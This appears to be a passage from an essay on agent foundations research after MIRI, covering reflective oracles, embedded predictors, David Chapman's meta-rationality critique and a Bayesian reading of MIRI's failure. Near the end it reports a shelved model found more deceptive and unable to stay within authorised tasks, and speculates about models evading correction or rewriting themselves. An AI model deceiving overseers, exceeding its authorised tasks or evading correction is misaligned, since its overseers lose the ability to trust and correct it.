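Taylor and three co-authors produced one of these later results. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves a problem that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. The paper is dated September 2024, the same month as Taylor's essay.

Kalai and Lehrer studied players who use Bayes' rule to learn about each other in a repeated game. A player will learn to predict the others if the player initially assigned a positive probability to their actual strategies. This condition, called the "grain of truth", is hard to meet. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies the other might use. Ann works out her best strategy given her uncertainty about Bob, but that strategy may not be on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his own best strategy may change to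 one that isn't on Ann's list, and so on. Simulation doesn't help, because Ann's program would have to simulate Bob's program simulating hers.

Wyeth and colleagues avoid this circularity with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about one another. A program can check whether another program will output "heads" with a probability above one half, even if that other program consults the same oracle. Suppose a program consults the oracle about itself and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's prediction. A fixed answer of yes or no would always be wrong. But the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability is exactly one half, so it answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs heads half the time, which is consistent with the oracle answering at random.

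They use this device to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and also the best strategies for players who are unsure which strategy in the class their opponents are using. In a repeated game with known rules, such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. Jan Leike, Taylor and Benya Fallenstein had published a solution in 2016, but it relied on players who experiment more than a strict Bayesian would, and it did not include a full proof for the case Kalai and Lehrer had asked about.

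This history is a reason to be cautious about calling such problems hopeless. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that no class of strategies could meet all of a set of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition was that every randomising strategy have a deterministic counterpart in the class. The class built with the oracle fails that condition but meets the others.

The solution is still far from a real negotiation. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but it can't detect when they have settled. All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

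### Agents inside the world they predict

Like Hutter's AIXI, the players in that work still treat their own strategy as separate from the world they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), whose authors are mostly at Google, studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else.

The difference matters when an agent meets its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other does, so it is the rational choice in classical game theory. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can treat its choice as evidence about what its copy will do. If it is certain their choices will match, it compares $3 with $1 and cooperates.

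This is progress on Taylor's decision theory gap, because the agent can now assign consequences to its own possible actions. It also takes a side in an old dispute between evidential decision theorists, who recommend the action that would be the best news, and causal decision theorists, who count only what the action brings about. Many causal decision theorists would still defect.

Meulemans and colleagues also extend the grain of truth result to these agents, using a new alternative to the reflective oracle. But they prove that even an agent whose beliefs include the right possibilities may never settle on the best response to those beliefs if it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. This happens in some environments, with some ways of measuring how simple a hypothesis is.

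Work on reflective oracles has continued. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) considers a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before and the others follow no rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern if an adversary uses the predictor's own predictions to choose the free bits. Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle does learn it. The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid that uses the rule to predict the repeated bits and copies the predictor on the others. The oracle makes this hybrid one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor can do worse than the hybrid only by a limited amount in total, and must eventually learn to predict the repeated bits. Kusum leaves open whether the ordinary predictor, suitably normalised, can learn similar rules that involve chance.

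Kusum wrote the paper during a research fellowship, with Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar of AIXI Labs as mentors. It builds on definitions from *Logical Induction*. The field is still small, as Taylor said in 2024, but it has attracted new people, including a sizeable group at Google. None of these three papers came from the team that left MIRI in 2024, and Taylor had moved to Median Group.

None of this work has advanced value loading. Wyeth's and Meulemans's agents receive their rewards as ready-made numbers between 0 and 1, and Kusum's predictor has no goals. Orthogonal, the organisation that Taylor singled out as still acting on MIRI's philosophy, did try to solve that problem. In 2023 its founder, Tamsin Leake, proposed giving an AI a purely mathematical goal that refers to the answers a person would give after a long time to think. The proposal still requires a way to identify that person,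 and what counts as their answer, within a mathematical description of the whole world.

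## What explains the failure, and what follows for AI alignment?

Researchers have continued to solve problems like MIRI's, so progress on the mathematics was possible. But solving every problem on MIRI's list would not answer David Chapman's objection that nobody can fully formalize the skill of applying formal systems.

### Pebbles and sheep

Chapman used to do AI research. He and Phil Agre wrote Pengi, a program that played an arcade game with hardly any internal representation of it, as the blog Drossbucket recounts in *Metarationality*. He defines his main terms in *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, a chapter on his website, Meaningness. By rationality he means formal, systematic methods, from mathematical logic to a company's personnel policy. Reasonableness is thinking and acting in ways that make sense and are likely to work, without a formal method. Meta-rationality is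 working out how to use both in a particular situation. Chapman considers formal methods hugely valuable and objects only to "rationalism", the belief that they are sufficient or that a fixed criterion defines correct thinking.

Chapman's simplest example, from a Meaningness chapter on counting, is a shepherd who lives before anyone has invented numbers. Each morning he drops a pebble into a bucket for every sheep that leaves the pen, and each evening he takes one out for every sheep that returns. When the bucket is empty, all the sheep are home. Chapman proves that this works by showing that the number of sheep outside and the number of pebbles in the bucket both start at zero, and every sheep that passes the gate changes both by one, so they stay equal.

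The proof assumes that a pebble is always one pebble. Field pebbles crumble, and if one breaks in the bucket, the shepherd has to decide whether the flake counts. If a ewe goes out fat and comes back thin, he should expect an extra lamb. He handles such cases with common sense. Rules about the size and hardness of pebbles could replace some of it, but Chapman thinks such rules can never cover every case. Chapman first read the story in Yudkowsky's essay *The Simple Truth*, and says Yudkowsky draws many of the same conclusions from it.

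According to Andy Matuschak's notes on Chapman's unfinished book, *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, Chapman argues that probabilities don't settle the doubtful cases. Alain has a few fine hairs left, mostly near his ears. Saying that he is bald with a probability of 73% doesn't help, because nobody is unsure about the hairs. Whether he counts as bald depends on why someone is asking. A Bayesian can reply that a barber doesn't need the word "bald", only a probability for how long the haircut will take. That is a good reply, but someone first had to decide that the time was what mattered. The woman with the job offer was missing the same step.

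In *Making meta-rationality available*, a draft chapter, Chapman illustrates meta-rationality with a graduate student who spends a week on a clever algorithm to avoid comparing every pair among about a thousand species. The student's advisor asks how long comparing every pair would take. There are about a million pairs, each requiring fewer than a thousand arithmetic operations, so a computer might take a minute, or a few hours at worst. The student had forgotten that the only goal was to finish the analysis and graduate.

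### Why no manual?

In *Meta-rational practices* (2024), Chapman says that there can't be a technical manual for meta-rationality, because real situations are indefinite in ways that definite methods can't handle. He adds that whenever a definite method is enough, one is doing rationality, not meta-rationality.

This makes Chapman's thesis hard to test. Suppose somebody turned the advisor's judgement into a rule that compares the cost of a programmer's week with the cost of computer time. He could count the rule as rationality and say that the meta-rational part is knowing when to use it. Yudkowsky's tenet about philosophical questions has the same weakness.

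Chapman's claim also covers only systems as he defines them. In Meaningness' *Comments on "Part Two"*, he tells a reader that he means, roughly, a set of rules that a person could consciously follow and that would fit in a book weighing less than ten kilograms. A neural network that distinguishes pebbles from flakes does not qualify, because nobody could follow its billions of numbers. So Chapman could be right about rulebooks even if a program can do everything the shepherd does. His argument is less of a problem for Yudkowsky, who wants a program, than for Taylor. She valued closure because people could use it to formalize their own decisions, and they would need something they could follow to do that.

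Taylor treats informal skills as necessary at present, whereas Chapman says that reasoning about how to apply rationality cannot be formally rational.

Yudkowsky answered Chapman in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). Euclidean geometry alone can't show anyone the way through a maze, but no route through any maze is shorter than the straight line between its ends. *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* treats ideal rationality in the same way, as a law that determines which thinking is better even when no one can carry out the ideal calculation. This answers the charge that Yudkowsky is offering a master method. It does not help the woman with the job offer, because the law ranks her options only after someone has described them.

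### Does Chapman have anything better?

Many of Yudkowsky's readers think Chapman has little to offer in place of what he criticises. *Metarationality* quotes one of them, Viliam, at length. He compared the many tools in the Sequences with what looked to him like a single idea about stages of mental development. After Chapman described how scientists redraw categories such as "planet", a reader in Meaningness' *Comments on "Interlude"* complained instead that they couldn't imagine a rationalist saying anything but "I already knew that" or "that's useful" in response.

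Chapman concedes much of this. He says that nobody yet has a fully worked-out theory of how reasonableness, rationality and meta-rationality fit together, and that "we simply don't know all that much about meta-rationality". By mid-2020 he had completed two of the five parts of *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, and he has posted drafts of later chapters since. His own project is therefore also incomplete, but a criticism of MIRI's project can be right without offering a better alternative.

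Scott Alexander made a stronger objection. He imagined someone telling Archimedes that people can judge by eye where a thrown stone will land, faster and more accurately than he could calculate it, so he should train this talent and forget about equations. This would have been bad advice, because mathematical physics gradually replaced work that people used to do by feel. Alexander thinks a mathematical account of thinking could do the same. Chapman replied that he would love a tidy system for how to think, but that he strongly believes there isn't one and that looking for it draws people away from useful, untidy methods. Alexander's argument is more convincing. *Logical Induction* is a small example of the gradual replacement he describes, and partial replacement is worth having even if it never becomes complete.

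### How much evidence is one failure?

Taylor says that the failure of one totalizing meta-worldview is Bayesian evidence for Chapman's view. The numbers below are only illustrative, but they show roughly how strong that evidence is, starting from three equally likely hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of failure | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure is impossible | 33% | 100% | 40% |
| Closure is possible, but beyond ten people in ten years | 33% | 100% | 40% |
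| Closure was within the team's reach, with a 50% chance of success | 33% | 50% | 20% |

The overall chance of failure was 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6, or 5/6. Dividing each hypothesis's share by 5/6 gives the last column. Taylor is right that the failure makes Chapman's view more likely, but it raises the probability of the view that the team was too small by just as much, because failure was certain if either view was true. If a team with closure in reach had only a 5% chance of success, the final figures would be about 34%, 34% and 32%, so the failure would barely change the probabilities.

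Evidence can separate impossibility from difficulty only if it is more likely under one than the other. Later progress, such as the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, might qualify. If such progress is twice as likely when closure is possible, the probability of impossibility falls from 40% to 25%, while the other two explanations rise from 40% to 50% and from 20% to 25%. Chapman could reject that assumption, since mathematicians might solve a problem about idealized players whether or not anyone can formalize a real negotiation. A general method for turning real situations into decision problems would be much stronger evidence against him. A language model can already draft a list of gambles for the woman with the job offer, but nobody has a formal standard for judging whether the list is good.

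### Other diagnoses

The commenter who blamed the size of the team thought the effort was well worth making and wanted to support more like it. Taylor doesn't quote Wei Dai or Michael Vassar on their earlier doubts, so readers can't tell whether the two objected to the team's size, its technical make-up or the philosophy itself.

Dai, known for early work on digital money, described his experience in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). He took up probability theory at about 20, decision theory at 25 and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy, at 35. He and others made some progress on the first two but found full solutions very hard to reach. He estimates that at each move, 90 to 99% of the people who had come that far did not continue. His account fits the diagnosis of too few researchers, but it also suggests that more researchers might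 not have been enough, because he kept finding that each problem depended on a more basic one.

A commenter on Dai's post blamed the failure on a lack of contact with reality, arguing that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning and that physicists who want to understand the fundamentals build particle accelerators. The commenter expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, the commenter mentioned practical decision-making and their own values. This answer makes the diagnosis plausible for value loading, where researchers need to learn what people want. The diagnosis is less plausible for logical uncertainty, because Turing worked out what computation is without an experiment, and mathematicians also get feedback when a proof fails.

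The difficulty of computation explains less of the failure than it seems to. Logical induction is far too slow to use, but Taylor's closure doesn't require a calculation to be feasible. Slowness helps explain why the research didn't lead to friendly AI, but it explains the gaps in the theory only if the theory must also cover how an agent should think with limited computing power.

Another commenter on Taylor's essay, tailcalled, attributed the failure to rationalists' mistaken assumption that the world is mostly homogeneous, so that someone who became very good at learning one part would find the rest easy. Tailcalled argued that learning physics, for example, doesn't teach anyone to run a company. An opponent replied that people discover the special tricks of every field, including farming, through consistent thinking and contact with the world. Tailcalled answered that nobody has contact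 with every field. A third participant thought tailcalled was mostly right about learning but offered next-word prediction as a possible exception, since systems trained that way could play Minecraft and prove theorems. Tailcalled attributed this to the variety of their training data.

Tailcalled has a point about people, who can't master every trade. But Solomonoff induction assumes only that some program could generate the observations, not that farming resembles physics. Such a predictor needs more data in a varied world, but the variety doesn't make it wrong. The argument is a stronger objection to Taylor's hope that people could formalize any decision within one framework, because they would still need to know about farming to describe a farm.

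The commenter who traced the project back to Democritus or Turing is right that one institute's failure can't refute it. But the project's long record consists mostly of reductions of particular things, such as heat, heredity and computation. That record gives us reason to expect that people will explain more of thinking, but little evidence about whether they will ever explain all of it.

### Should anyone expect an elegant theory?

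Cole Wyeth, the lead author of the paper on players who predict each other, raised a related doubt in *We are confused about agency* (February 2026). The title is a common saying in agent foundations, and people usually offer it as a reason to delay advanced AI until mathematicians have done more work. Wyeth gave a probability of about 65% that "confused" is the wrong word. He thinks agency is like life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and many different mechanisms. A biologist can understand life fairly well without a single elegant theory of it.

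One critic compared expected utility theory to physics before Einstein, when physicists had useful equations for space and time but anomalies pointed to a better theory. The critic thinks the anomalies in expected utility theory do too. Wyeth replied that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, and that he sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited time and computing power. Another critic said that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are relaxed. Wyeth agreed, but pointed out that this describes what such a theory would be like and doesn't show that one exists.

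Wyeth is right about the logic. Research on limited reasoners is also consistent with his view, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies the term to a range of models that weaken or reject the assumptions of perfect rationality. But the variety alone doesn't show whether a unifying idea is missing. As a third critic observed, a biologist before Darwin could also have pointed to a large and varied literature.

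Wyeth would concentrate on narrower questions, such as how one AI system could reliably let another correct it. He calls AI safety an engineering problem with a definite goal, like landing on the moon. His critics replied that researchers are still working on the equivalent of the basic rocket equation, and that an AI able to rewrite itself might discard whatever feature they had studied. They think researchers need a general theory of minds to know which features will last. This is the best argument in the exchange for the broader research, though it matters only if AI systems rewrite themselves thoroughly enough to discard such features.

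### Does alignment need compiled philosophy?

LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page describes the same split, between people who think alignment depends on resolving fundamental confusions about agents and people who prefer more ordinary approaches. The practical case for executable philosophy depends on the prediction that developers won't be able to get an AI far more capable than people to behave well unless someone first answers certain philosophical questions precisely enough to program the answers. This empirical prediction is untested, because nobody has built and aligned such an AI by either route.

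The commenter who was building a company took nearly the opposite view, at least for the near future. This commenter thought the danger came from reckless AI companies and weak regulation, not from missing theories of rational choice, and that ordinary decent values would be good enough to avoid most of the very worst outcomes. Dai worried about surviving into a dystopia run by an AI aligned only "in some narrow technical sense". Much of their disagreement is about timing, since the commenter also wanted better philosophy eventually, once people had gained more time. One of Dai's acquaintances expected an aligned AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and would leave the philosophy to the copies. Such plans work only if nobody makes an irreversible philosophical mistake first.

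Meanwhile, developers have been using ordinary language to guide their models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the company's guidance for its models around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI says that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. This approach didn't require anyone at OpenAI to write an algorithm for care, and it is closer to Chapman's reasonableness than to Yudkowsky's programmer at the whiteboard, although a computer interprets the guidance.

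It doesn't always work. Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

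Neither fact shows whether Yudkowsky's prediction is right. Models that mostly follow written principles today might stop once they are capable enough to evade correction. And the shelved model doesn't show that its developers lacked a definition of honesty. They recognised the deception and held the model back, so they may have known what they wanted but been unable to train it in. A precise theory of goodness would not fix that, though a better theory of agents might help explain it. Better evidence for Yudkowsky would be a model that faithfully followed its principles and still did something terrible because the principles were vague or mistaken.

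### Can AI do the missing work?

AI systems now prove famous open conjectures, often in a form that a computer can check line by line. If MIRI mainly lacked people to find proofs, its remaining problems should soon become much easier. For example, once Garrabrant and colleagues had their criterion for good prices, they needed to find a proof that a program could meet it.

Choosing the criterion required judgments that no proof checker can make, such as whether resisting exploitation by traders with limited computing power is the right standard for beliefs about mathematics, or which of 17 attractive properties a theory can do without. An AI can suggest standards and quickly work out their consequences, which would help people discard bad ones, but someone still has to judge whether the remaining standard captures what they meant. Dai wants AI systems to be competent at philosophy for this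 reason, but people who disagree about philosophy will also find it hard to agree on which systems are competent.

Being able to produce proofs easily would at least help distinguish between two of the hypotheses in the calculation above. If AI systems do the equivalent of thousands of years of mathematical work on MIRI's problems and closure is no nearer, it will be much harder to blame the failure on the size of the team.
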